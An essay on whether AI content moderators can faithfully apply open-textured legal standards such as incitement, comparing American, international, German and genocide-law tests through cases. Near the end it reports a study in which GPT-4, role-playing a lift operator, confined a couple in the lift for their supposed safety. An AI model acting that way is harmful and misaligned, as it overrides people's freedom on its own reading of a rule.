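# Whether AI systems can faithfully apply open-textured legal standards such as incitement

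## What an open-textured standard is and what it means to apply one faithfully

Incitement is speech that the law forbids because it urges others to commit unlawful acts or, in some legal systems, to hate a group. Telling an angry crowd outside a house to burn it down is a settled example, but other cases are less clear, and courts decide them one at a time. Online platforms now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to apply the same category to what their users write, as Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*.

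Suppose a town has seen a week of protests outside a hostel for asylum seekers, and a resident writes in a local group: "The hostel on Mill Road is full again tonight. Our grandfathers would have known what to do." The resident names a place and a time to readers who have been protesting there, but doesn't ask them to do anything. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is incitement. One might see a call to violence that every reader will understand, and another an ugly but lawful remark. It would help to know more facts, such as who the resident is and what the group discussed the night before, and to know the jurisdiction, since the legal test differs between countries, but some posts would remain doubtful even then.

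### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann's example is a cat in the next room. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, nothing speakers have said about cats so far would settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann thought "gold" was open-textured too, even though chemists can define gold by its spectrum, because a substance might one day pass all the chemical tests for gold and also emit an unknown kind of radiation.

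Such gaps also open in practice, often when an assumption behind the ordinary use of a word fails. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn. The word was easy to apply while the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child. Once these can be two different women, speakers have to decide whether the word applies in the new cases, let it take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture can remain after any of these changes.

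H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, gave law its own version of the idea. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with them at all. Around that core lies "a penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Neither logic nor the object itself settles how to classify such a case, so someone "must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word covers it.

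Hart took up Waismann's term three years later, in *The Concept of Law*. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton 2023) argues that the two men were describing different things, because Waismann was attacking a theory of meaning while Hart wanted to explain why courts have gaps to fill. That seems right, and Hart's usage is the relevant one for incitement. In this sense, a term has open texture when its central cases are clear but nothing fixes in advance how it applies to new or borderline ones. The penumbra is the set of cases on which competent people applying the term can reasonably differ.

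Lon Fuller of Harvard disputed that the core is as simple as Hart made it. In a reply that same year, he asked about a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. Everyone would call it a vehicle, but does the rule keep it out? Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller was objecting mainly to the idea that language alone determines the core, and had little quarrel with the penumbra. Fuller thought a reader may also need to know what the rule is for. The same problem arises with incitement. A historian who quotes a genocidal radio broadcast repeats words that were clearly incitement when they were aired, but does not incite anyone by quoting them.

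The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real example of the problem, an English case from 1951. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed them, partly because the regulations existed to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Both courts knew what "vehicle" means in English, but they disagreed over what Parliament had done by using the word in that Act. The coop might not have counted as a vehicle under a tax on vehicles.

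### Vagueness, ambiguity and contested concepts

Open texture has some near neighbours, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning with a blurred boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the legal example of a bald tyre. Losing a single molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so repeating that step seems to prove that no tyre ever goes bald. The mathematician Émile Borel, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, thought questions about whether "heap" applies were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". A criminal court does require one, and legislators can often make one possible by setting a number, such as a minimum depth of tread. Waismann held that open texture can't be removed this way, since nobody can write a definition that settles doubts nobody has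 thought of yet. How sharply open texture differs from vagueness is disputed. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a recent paper, objects to Waismann's treating open texture as merely the possibility of vagueness.

An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Incitement" can likewise mean urging people to commit a crime or stirring up hatred. Specifying the intended meaning removes the ambiguity, but that meaning will still be vague. For example, defining incitement as urging people to commit a crime does not settle how strongly the speaker must urge them.

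People go on arguing about some concepts even after everyone has explained what they mean. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives art, democracy and the Christian tradition as examples. Gallie imagines a sports championship with no points or official judges, in which the title goes to whoever plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and each side's supporters insist that their team are the true champions. To be contested in this way, a concept must credit someone with a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and changing circumstances must be able to modify it unpredictably. The rival users must also know that others contest their use, and have some grasp of the criteria those others rely on.

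Incitement is not strictly an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense, because his concepts are terms of praise and "incitement" is a term of condemnation. But arguments about borderline cases of incitement tend to draw on ideas that do fit, such as what a democracy owes to speakers and to the people they target. A more important difference is that part of a court's job is to settle the argument, at least for the case at hand, whereas in Gallie's account nobody has the authority to settle it.

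### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can choose how much to leave open. A rule fixes in advance which facts trigger a result, while a standard names a criterion and leaves whoever applies it to weigh the circumstances of each case. Speeding laws are the usual example. A 65 mph limit, the figure used in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000), is a rule because a driver who goes faster has broken it regardless of any other fact. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because whether a driver has broken it depends on circumstances such as fog, traffic or a school at the roadside.

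*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the choice partly as a question of when costs arise. Rules typically cost more to write than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. The choice also shifts power, because the drafter of a rule makes the important decisions beforehand, while a standard leaves them to the judge or official who applies it. Most laws mix the two. Even a rule has a penumbra, as Hart's park example shows. It is usually smaller than a standard's, but in exchange the rule catches some harmless conduct and misses some that is harmful.

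Incitement is much closer to a standard than to a rule. Platforms have tried to make such categories more rule-like by writing ever more detailed instructions for moderators. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) traced this in Facebook's hate speech policy, which became more rule-like over the years until 2025. They argue that enforcement by language models has had the opposite effect, because a model adapts its decisions to context in ways that outsiders can hardly predict or inspect. If they are right, writing a tighter rule does not automatically return discretion to the drafter.

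### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt, and a prompt is enough to make the model a classifier, which sorts items into categories. The prompt might contain a definition of incitement, the post about the hostel and a request to answer "yes" or "no". The model answers, with reasons if asked, and the platform's software removes the post or leaves it up accordingly. If the prompt contains no definition, the model relies only on the sense of "incitement" it learned in training.

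Let L be the set of posts that the standard covers and M the set that the model flags under it. If the model applied the standard perfectly, L and M would be identical. In practice, the model wrongly flags some posts (those in M but not L) and misses others (those in L but not M).

Silent broadening is the first error (M outside L), in which the model applies the standard to cases it does not cover and still labels them "incitement". Silent narrowing (L outside M) occurs when the model misses cases the standard does cover, but its results are still presented as a check for incitement. Both errors are silent because the label stays the same. If a platform announced a ban on insults, it would be widening its policy openly, and people could object. A model that counts insults as incitement has the same effect on users, even though no one decided to ban insults. A few scattered mistakes need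 not mean that the scope has shifted. The sign of a shift is errors with something in common, such as a run of wrongly flagged posts that are all offensive but contain no call to act.

Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged posts that meet the standard, so it falls when the model broadens the standard. Recall is the share of posts meeting the standard that the model flags, so it falls when the model narrows the standard. Suppose a platform tries three models on 1,000 posts, of which 50 are unlawful.

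| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 50 | 120 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged (M outside L) | 20 | 75 | 0 |
| Missed (L outside M) | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Precision | 60% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Model B broadens the standard and Model C narrows it, as the number of posts each flags would suggest. Model A's errors are harder to detect. It flags exactly 50 posts, which is the correct total, but 20 lawful posts are removed and 20 unlawful ones stay up. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Model A gets 960 of the 1,000 posts right, or 96%, but a model that flagged nothing would score 95% because unlawful posts are so rare. That rarity also explains how Model A can be wrong about only 2% of the lawful posts and still be wrong in 40% of its flags.

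Cohen's kappa, in the table's last row, corrects for this. It measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, and it can compare two lawyers or a court and a model. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). For Model A, two labellers who each flagged 5% of posts at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is the score of the model that flags nothing. Kappa doesn't distinguish between types of error, so Models A and C score almost the same even though one takes down 20 lawful posts and the other takes down none.

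This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows what is in L, which is reasonable for core cases. But L has no settled boundary in the penumbra, where an answer counted as the model's error may only be a disagreement with one reasonable lawyer.

### Three senses of "faithful"

A model can be faithful to the outcomes of the courts, meaning that it flags the posts they would hold unlawful and no others. Precision and recall measure this well where the right answers are known, but they reveal little about how the model reached its answers. Suppose a model flagged every post that was hostile to migrants and included a street address. It might score well for months if those two features happened to coincide with incitement in the posts it saw, but it would miss a call to violence that gave no address.

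A stricter demand is that the model apply the same test as the courts and base its verdict on the same elements, the separate conditions that must all hold before a legal category applies. The model's stated reasons are not enough to show that it does this, because it can write a paragraph about intent regardless of what determined its answer. A better check is to change one element of the post, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

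Neither demand helps much with the hostel post if competent lawyers really do divide over it and no court has ruled, because there is no outcome to copy and the test doesn't settle the case. The remaining question is who has the authority to decide. The appeal court's reading of "vehicle" prevailed because the law allowed that court to overrule the magistrates, whether or not its reading was the better one linguistically. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that when institutions settle a meaning, there are usually identifiable authors and reasons that others can contest or appeal, and that a model's reading typically lacks those safeguards. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model settling on one of several legitimate readings without them. A model that respects authority over the penumbra would follow a ruling where one exists and otherwise say that the case is open or pass it to someone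 entitled to decide it.

The three can conflict. For example, a model that refers doubtful posts to a human reviewer will have lower recall than one that guesses if the scorer counts every referral as a miss.

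## What the law of incitement asks a judge to find

A model can apply a legal test for incitement only if someone has chosen which one, and a prompt that asks only whether a post is "incitement" doesn't specify one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the U.S. Supreme Court once wrote that "every idea is an incitement", because people act on what they believe. Legal systems all define the word more narrowly than that, but in different ways. American incitement law covers urging people to break the law more or less immediately. International human rights law is mainly concerned with stirring up hatred against national, racial or religious groups. Germany has separate offences for public calls to commit crimes (section 111 of the Criminal Code) and for stirring up hatred against part of the population (section 130), and English translations tend to call both "incitement".

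### The American test

The American test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. In the film he wore Klan regalia, complained that the government was suppressing white people, and warned that "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000, and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

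The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Lawyers usually break this into direction (the speaker aims at lawless action), imminence (the action is about to happen) and likelihood, all of which must be present. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Court had used something closer to a sliding scale, on which a grave enough danger could justify punishing speech even if the danger was improbable. Under *Brandenburg*, the gravity of the harm doesn't make up for a missing element.

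In *Brandenburg*, the justices struck down the Ohio law because neither its text nor the trial judge's instructions distinguished inciting violence from merely advocating it. They did not rule on whether the Klan leader's speech was incitement, so the judgment defines the test, but examples of how it applies have to come from later cases.

Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a single sentence. Police had just cleared antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would "take the fucking street later", or possibly "again". The Indiana courts found that he meant to incite further lawless action and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court disagreed. Two witnesses had testified that Hess did not seem to be urging the crowd on or addressing anyone in particular, and the majority wrote that at worst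 he was advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time".

Justice Rehnquist dissented, joined by two colleagues. He pointed out that Hess had spoken loudly while facing a crowd that had just been blocking the police, and that his words could be taken as a call for more or less immediate action. He also thought an appeal court should not replace the trial court's inferences with its own. Nobody in the case disputed the *Brandenburg* test, but the justices disagreed about what "later" meant in context and whose reading of the evidence should prevail.

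In the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the words were much more threatening. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had been boycotting white merchants since 1966. Charles Evers, a civil rights leader, warned in speeches that if people broke the boycott, their own people would break their necks, and that the sheriff could not sleep beside them at night. The merchants sued and won damages for seven years of lost business. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It accepted that the audience might have understood Evers as inviting violence, but held that the First Amendment protected his speeches, which were mostly passionate appeals for unity.

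The Court also gave weight to what happened afterwards. With one possible exception, the violence of 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's speech that year, and the trial judge had found no violence after his 1969 speech. If violence had followed his words, the justices wrote, there would have been "a substantial question" about his liability. This fits a little awkwardly with a test of likelihood, which concerns the risk at the time of the speech. The aftermath can still serve as evidence, since calm suggests that the risk was low. But a platform that has to decide within minutes can't wait for that evidence.

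In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to punish someone for a threat, the state must prove that the speaker was at least reckless about how threatening the words were. Incitement requires more. The Court described the requirement as specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge", a passage the Colorado Supreme Court quoted in *Anderson v. Griswold* (2023). In criminal law, people act with purpose if they want a result and with knowledge if they are practically certain of it. A speaker who sees a serious risk that the crowd will riot, and carries on regardless, is only reckless. "Presumably" leaves some doubt about where the line falls, and the Colorado court noted that it is also unclear whether civil cases require specific intent at all.

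Courts now often work from a restatement of the *Brandenburg* test by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. It requires that the speech explicitly or implicitly encouraged violence or lawless action, that the speaker intended this result, and that imminent violence or lawless action was likely. The word "implicitly" draws on *Hess*, where the justices looked for any "rational inference from the import of the language", so a speaker can't escape liability just by avoiding direct commands. *Brandenburg* itself requires the speaker to aim at *imminent* lawless action, but the restatement uses "imminent" only in the part about likelihood. The Colorado court quoted the restatement but still required intent to produce imminent lawless action, a requirement that a model with only the restatement in its prompt might not apply.

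### Article 20(2) and the Rabat factors

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to this article, so that it would not have to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

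Under the article, a speaker must advocate hatred and, in doing so, incite something further, such as discrimination or an attack. Lawyers tend to shorten this to "incitement to hatred", and a reader who sees only the short form can easily miss the second requirement. Someone who tells an audience to despise a religious minority has advocated hatred, but whether this incites anyone to discriminate or attack is a separate question.

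The fullest guidance is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in Morocco in 2012 after a series of workshops organised by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Its text appears in OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). For definitions, the plan draws on the Camden Principles, which the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 prepared. The principles define hatred as an intense and irrational emotion of enmity or detestation towards the group. Advocacy requires an intention to promote that hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against the group's members.

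Because limits on speech are supposed to be exceptional, the experts proposed a high threshold for criminal cases, with six parts:

- **Context:** the social and political situation when the speaker spoke.
- **Speaker:** the speaker's standing, particularly with the audience.
- **Intent:** negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely circulating someone else's material.
- **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the speech was, its style, and the kind of argument it used.
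- **Extent:** how public the speech was, how far it reached, how often the speaker repeated it, and whether the audience had the means to act.
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting actual action against the group, with a fairly direct causal link.

It isn't obvious how the six parts fit together. According to OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a statement must fulfil all six to be a criminal offence, and UN guidance reproduced by the Carter Center likewise requires all of them. That works for intent, which a speaker either had or did not have, and for likelihood, which a judge can test by asking whether the probability was reasonable. It is harder to see what it would mean to "fulfil" context, which the plan itself describes as bearing on intent and causation. It seems more natural to read intent and likelihood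 as true elements, and the other four parts as factors a judge uses mostly to decide whether those two are present and whether the speech was severe enough. Turning the list into six yes-or-no questions for a model would be simple, but it could give a different result from weighing the parts together.

The experts also found that governments often fail to prosecute real cases of incitement, while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. In the terms used for models, human authorities were both narrowing and broadening the standard.

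### Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code

Section 130(1) is the first paragraph of the German offence of *Volksverhetzung*, roughly "stirring up the people". It requires an act that attacks a protected group and has a link to the public peace.

The attacking act can be stirring up hatred against the group, calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or attacking the human dignity of others by insulting the group, maliciously making it contemptible or defaming it. A prosecutor needs to prove only one of these, but they are easy to confuse. An insult is enough only if it attacks human dignity, which German courts take to mean something like denying people's right to live as equals in the community.

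Section 130(1) protects national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, along with "parts of the population". That last phrase covers many groups that Article 20(2) does not list. German courts have applied it to asylum seekers living in Germany, for instance. Section 130(1) also covers attacks on an individual for belonging to one of these groups.

Finally, the speech must be capable of disturbing the public peace, though no disturbance has to occur or be imminent. The Federal Constitutional Court limited this element in 2009, when it held, in a case about another paragraph of section 130, that protecting the public peace does not mean protecting citizens from being unsettled by provocative opinions. The court also requires judges to rule out plausible lawful readings of ambiguous words before they convict. In 2010 it overturned convictions over posters in Augsburg that called for sending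 foreigners home, because the lower courts had not shown that the posters attacked anyone's human dignity. Hostile and offensive speech can therefore be lawful in Germany too, and later experiments tested models on this distinction.

### Direct and public incitement to genocide

Incitement to genocide is a separate offence. *Special considerations for hate speech*, from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), traces it to the Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which both make "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" a crime. The leading judgment is *Nahimana*, known as the Media case, from the UN tribunal for Rwanda. Ferdinand Nahimana helped found RTLM, the radio station that broadcast against Tutsis before and during the 1994 genocide. His co-defendants were another RTLM founder and the editor of an extremist newspaper.

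The speaker must call directly for genocide, do so publicly, and intend both to incite others and to destroy the group in whole or in part. Nobody has to act on the call. Whether the call is direct depends on how its intended audience understood the words in context, so even a coded phrase can be direct if the audience knows the code. But the appeals judges added in 2007 that a court cannot convict if the words remain ambiguous even in context.

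The appeals judges therefore disagreed with the trial judges about the radio station, RTLM. The trial judges had convicted Nahimana partly because of what RTLM broadcast before the killing began on the night of 6 April 1994. The appeals judges accepted that those broadcasts stirred up ethnic hatred, but did not find it proven that they called directly for genocide. They found such calls in broadcasts after that date and upheld part of Nahimana's conviction on that basis. The earlier broadcasts might well have satisfied Article 20(2).

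### The tests side by side

| | United States (*Brandenburg*) | Article 20(2) with the Rabat factors | Germany, section 130(1) | Incitement to genocide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the speech must do | Encourage lawless action, openly or by implication | Advocate hatred so as to incite discrimination, hostility or violence | Stir up hatred, call for violent or arbitrary measures, or attack human dignity by insult, malicious contempt or defamation | Call directly for genocide, as the audience understands the words |
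| Target group | None needed | National, racial or religious | National, racial, religious or ethnic group, or part of the population | National, ethnic, racial or religious |
| State of mind | Specific intent | Intent; recklessness is not enough | Intent; for some elements, accepting a foreseen result is enough | Intent to incite and genocidal intent |
| Publicity | Not needed | Intention to promote hatred publicly; reach also counts | No separate element, but relevant to the public peace | Required |
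| Imminence | Required | Considered with likelihood | Not required | Not required |
| Risk of harm | Lawless action must be likely | Reasonable probability of action against the group | Speech must be fit to disturb the public peace | No separate element |
| Must harm follow? | No, except to recover damages | No | No | No |

### One speech under three tests

Suppose a candidate for the local council, whose party is streaming the speech online, addresses three hundred people in the market square of the town with the hostel on Mill Road. "The Syrians here are vermin," the candidate says. "Decent people should hate them. One day this town will rise up and drive them out with clubs." The crowd applauds and goes home.

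An American court would almost certainly hold that the First Amendment protects the speech. A judge might find that it encourages violence, and even that the candidate wants violence to happen, but without imminence the case fails, however vile the words are. "One day" is at least as indefinite as the "later" in Hess, and nothing suggests that the crowd was about to act.

A German court would probably convict. Calling people vermin and telling listeners to hate them stirs up hatred, and can also be an attack on their human dignity. The remark about clubs might also count as a call for violence. The Syrians in the town are a protected group. The candidate spoke in public, to a large audience, in a place that had already seen a week of protests, so a judge would have good grounds to find the speech fit to disturb the public peace. "One day" is a weak defence, because section 130(1) does not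 require imminence.

Under the Rabat factors, the answer is less certain. The context is tense, the language is direct, the audience is fairly large, and the candidate openly asks people to hate a national group. Likelihood is the difficult factor, because a judge would have to find a reasonable probability that listeners would act against Syrians, and two careful judges could disagree about that. The act need not be violent, since Article 20(2) also covers discrimination. If local landlords had turned Syrian tenants away after the candidate's previous speech, the case for incitement would be considerably stronger.

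Small changes to the facts can affect the three tests differently. If the crowd has brought clubs, and the candidate points towards Mill Road and tells people to go there now, all three tests are probably met. If the candidate says "asylum seekers" instead of "Syrians", the results under the American and German tests don't change, but under Article 20(2) someone must now show that the hatred is based on nationality, race or religion and not just legal status.

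The pattern reverses if the candidate tells an angry crowd holding bricks to smash the windows of the tax office immediately. That is a strong case of incitement in the United States, but it falls outside Article 20(2) and section 130(1) because the candidate isn't attacking a protected group. (Section 111 would cover it in Germany.) The American test is therefore not just a stricter version of the German one. A model could use the word "incitement" throughout its reports while applying the German sense to an American case. It would then broaden the standard by flagging the speech about Syrians and narrow it by missing the one about the tax office.

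### When judges disagree about the same words

Choosing a test doesn't settle every case. In March 2016, protesters interrupted Donald Trump's campaign rally in Louisville, Kentucky. Trump told the crowd to "get 'em out of here", and added "don't hurt 'em". Audience members pushed and struck three protesters, who sued Trump for inciting a riot under Kentucky law.

In *Nwanguma v. Trump*, the federal district judge let the claim proceed in 2017. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decide whether they make a plausible case. He read "get 'em out of here" as an order to the audience and thought it plausible that the order had at least implicitly encouraged violence. The Sixth Circuit reversed him in 2018, treating the words themselves as decisive. It reasoned that Trump had asked for the protesters to be removed, rather than for a riot, and had expressly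 told people not to hurt them. In its view, some listeners' use of force could not turn protected speech into incitement.

*The Trump Exception to the Constitution* (Canon, 2024) places the case among a series of failed suits over violence at Trump's rallies, and considers judges' attitudes as part of the explanation. That may be right, but even apart from those attitudes, people can reasonably disagree about whether telling a crowd to remove people is an instruction to use force when the speaker also says "don't hurt 'em."

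The Colorado courts faced a similar problem with Trump's speech in Washington on 6 January 2021, shortly before his supporters attacked the Capitol. Voters had asked the courts to keep him off the state's primary ballot under Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars certain officials who have engaged in insurrection from holding office again. The trial judge found that he had incited the attack, but concluded that Section 3 did not apply to presidents. The state's Supreme Court agreed that he had incited the attack but held that Section 3 did apply to presidents, and by four votes to three it ordered him off the ballot. It used the Sixth Circuit's three-part test from *Nwanguma* but, unlike the Sixth Circuit in that case, found incitement.

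Trump had told the crowd to march to the Capitol "peacefully and patriotically", a phrase similar to "don't hurt 'em". The Colorado majority called it an isolated reference that could not cancel what came nearly an hour later, when he told people to "fight like hell" just before they set off. Timing explains part of the difference between the rulings, since in Louisville the calming words came almost immediately. But the Colorado judges also considered much more evidence, including Trump's comments about violence at rallies since 2015, an expert's testimony about how extremist supporters understood him, and the official warnings before the event. To establish intent, they relied partly on his conduct after the attack began, including a 2:24 p.m. tweet criticising the vice president and his failure to tell the rioters to go home until 4:17.

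Trump argued that the judges should have considered the speech only in its immediate setting. The majority replied that there must be some limit to how far back a court can look, but declined to say where it lies. Lawyers on both sides took up the point at the U.S. Supreme Court. *Amicus Brief of Floyd Abrams et al* (2024) argued that courts must consider what a speaker said and did before and after the speech. The James Madison Center for Free Speech (2024) argued against treating the speech as incitement. A legal commentary, *A User's Guide to Trump v. Anderson, Part 4* (2024), took a position in between. It said Trump's intent was a close question based on the speech itself, but that he was on "much thinner ice" over his conduct once the break-in was under way. That seems the fairest assessment, because watching a riot without stopping it is evidence that a speaker wanted one, but weaker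 evidence of what he intended when he began to speak.

In March 2024, in *Trump v. Anderson*, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to reverse the Colorado judgment because a state may not enforce Section 3 against a presidential candidate. They did not decide whether the speech was incitement.

The speech is also the subject of civil suits in Washington. Judge Amit Mehta held in 2022 that it was plausibly incitement, in a preliminary ruling like the district judge's in *Nwanguma*. The dispute has since turned to whether Trump is immune because he was president at the time. Hoffman (2026) reported in June, in *Trump, Eyeing Supreme Court Appeal, Wins Delay in Ruling Holding Him Responsible*, that Mehta had ruled that Trump's role in the riot fell outside the "perimeter" of the presidency. The Justice Department has asked the federal appeals court in Washington to treat the speech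 as official conduct, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act*. If the department succeeds, the suits could end without a ruling on what "fight like hell" meant.

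## What vagueness doctrine demands of a standard and of its enforcers

American courts strike down some laws for being too uncertain, under a constitutional doctrine called void for vagueness. A law is void if it fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. It is not void merely because judges can disagree about hard cases, such as whether "get 'em out of here" is incitement. A language model that applied a vague law consistently might give people better notice of what the law forbids, but it is less obvious that it would help prevent arbitrary enforcement.

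### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

In 1969, about 200 people demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over its treatment of Black students. A court convicted one of them, Richard Grayned, partly for breaking a city ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court said that vague laws can trap people who had no warning that they were doing anything illegal. It said such laws also leave "basic policy matters" to police officers, judges and juries, who settle them case by case according to their own views.

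Yet the Court upheld the noise ordinance. Illinois courts had already read similar wording in another law to require an imminent threat of violence, so the justices expected them to read this one narrowly too. On that reading, the ordinance covered only noise that was disrupting school activity or was about to.

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law required people wandering the streets to produce "credible and reliable" identification when an officer asked, and police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson under it about fifteen times in less than two years. A state court had tried to make the law more precise by requiring "reasonable assurance" that the identification was genuine, but the officer on the spot still decided what was reasonable. The Supreme Court called guidelines for enforcement the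 more important part of vagueness doctrine.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed at least fifteen years in prison for illegal gun possession on anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Violent felonies included any crime that posed a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, and decide whether that was risky enough. Lower courts disagreed even about how to approach this question. In its fifth case on the clause in nine years, the Supreme Court gave up trying to find a stable meaning.

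The Court also rejected the idea that a law can't be vague if it clearly covers some conduct, so a standard with some settled cases can still be too vague if very many others are unclear. But the Court did not doubt laws that apply a "substantial risk" test to someone's real conduct, so a law can leave a question of degree to judgment and still be valid. The likelihood element in *Brandenburg* is such a test because it concerns an actual speaker and crowd.

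### Speech laws and the European test

Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, and less in laws that restrict speech. Little is lost if a driver slows down because he isn't sure what counts as a reasonable speed, but a speaker who isn't sure what counts as incitement may say nothing, and lawful speech then disappears without anyone bringing a case. The Court worried in *Grayned* that uncertain people would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than necessary. Vague speech laws also make it easy for officials to punish opinions they dislike and ignore similar speech from their allies.

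Similarly, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires restrictions on expression to be "prescribed by law", among other conditions. The leading case arose when the *Sunday Times* planned an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects. Victims were still suing the company that had sold it in Britain, and the English courts banned the article as contempt of court, relying on principles that judges had developed without a statute.

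In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that judge-made law counts as "law". People must be able to find the law and to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with a lawyer's advice if necessary. Contempt law passed this test, but the ban on the newspaper's article still violated Article 10 because it was not necessary in a democratic society. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), a case about telephone tapping, the court added that the law must indicate how much discretion officials have and how they may use it. This requirement is close to the second ground of American vagueness doctrine, the risk of arbitrary enforcement.

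### The part of the law outside the text

Both systems judge a law by its text and the decisions that interpret it, and many broadly worded standards survive only because courts have narrowed them. One federal statute punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to live in the United States illegally. In ordinary English, that would include a woman who begs her undocumented brother to stay. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court read the words in their narrower criminal-law sense, as soliciting or assisting a crime, and upheld the statute. The challenge in *Hansen* was for overbreadth, meaning that the law reached too much protected speech, but a narrowing interpretation can cure vagueness in the same way.

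Courts can also invalidate individual words in a law. In *United States v. Miselis* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the Anti-Riot Act could not punish speech merely for tending to "encourage" or "promote" a riot. The court severed those words and left the rest of the Act in force, but the printed statute still contains them.

A model with only the statute in its prompt therefore lacks part of the law. It may have learned some of the missing court decisions in training, but the prompt doesn't specify which ones apply. In both examples, the likely error is applying the statute too broadly without flagging it, because the text covers more than courts enforce.

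*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar gap in how developers train models on written principles. Courts limit differences in interpretation through precedent, appeals and the power to strike down vague rules, but the training process has no equivalent. In the paper's example, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, role-played operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, GPT-4 decided to shut a couple in the lift for their own safety, though it later released them. One can read "harm" that way, and the model had no earlier ruling on whether confining people was itself a harm.

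### Texas House Bill 18

Texas's House Bill 18 required social media companies to keep users they knew to be minors from seeing content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" listed harms, including suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying and grooming. Two days before the law took effect in September 2024, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked this requirement in *CCIA v. Paxton* (2024), a suit by two technology trade groups. He refused to narrow the law and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, was unconstitutionally vague, and conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

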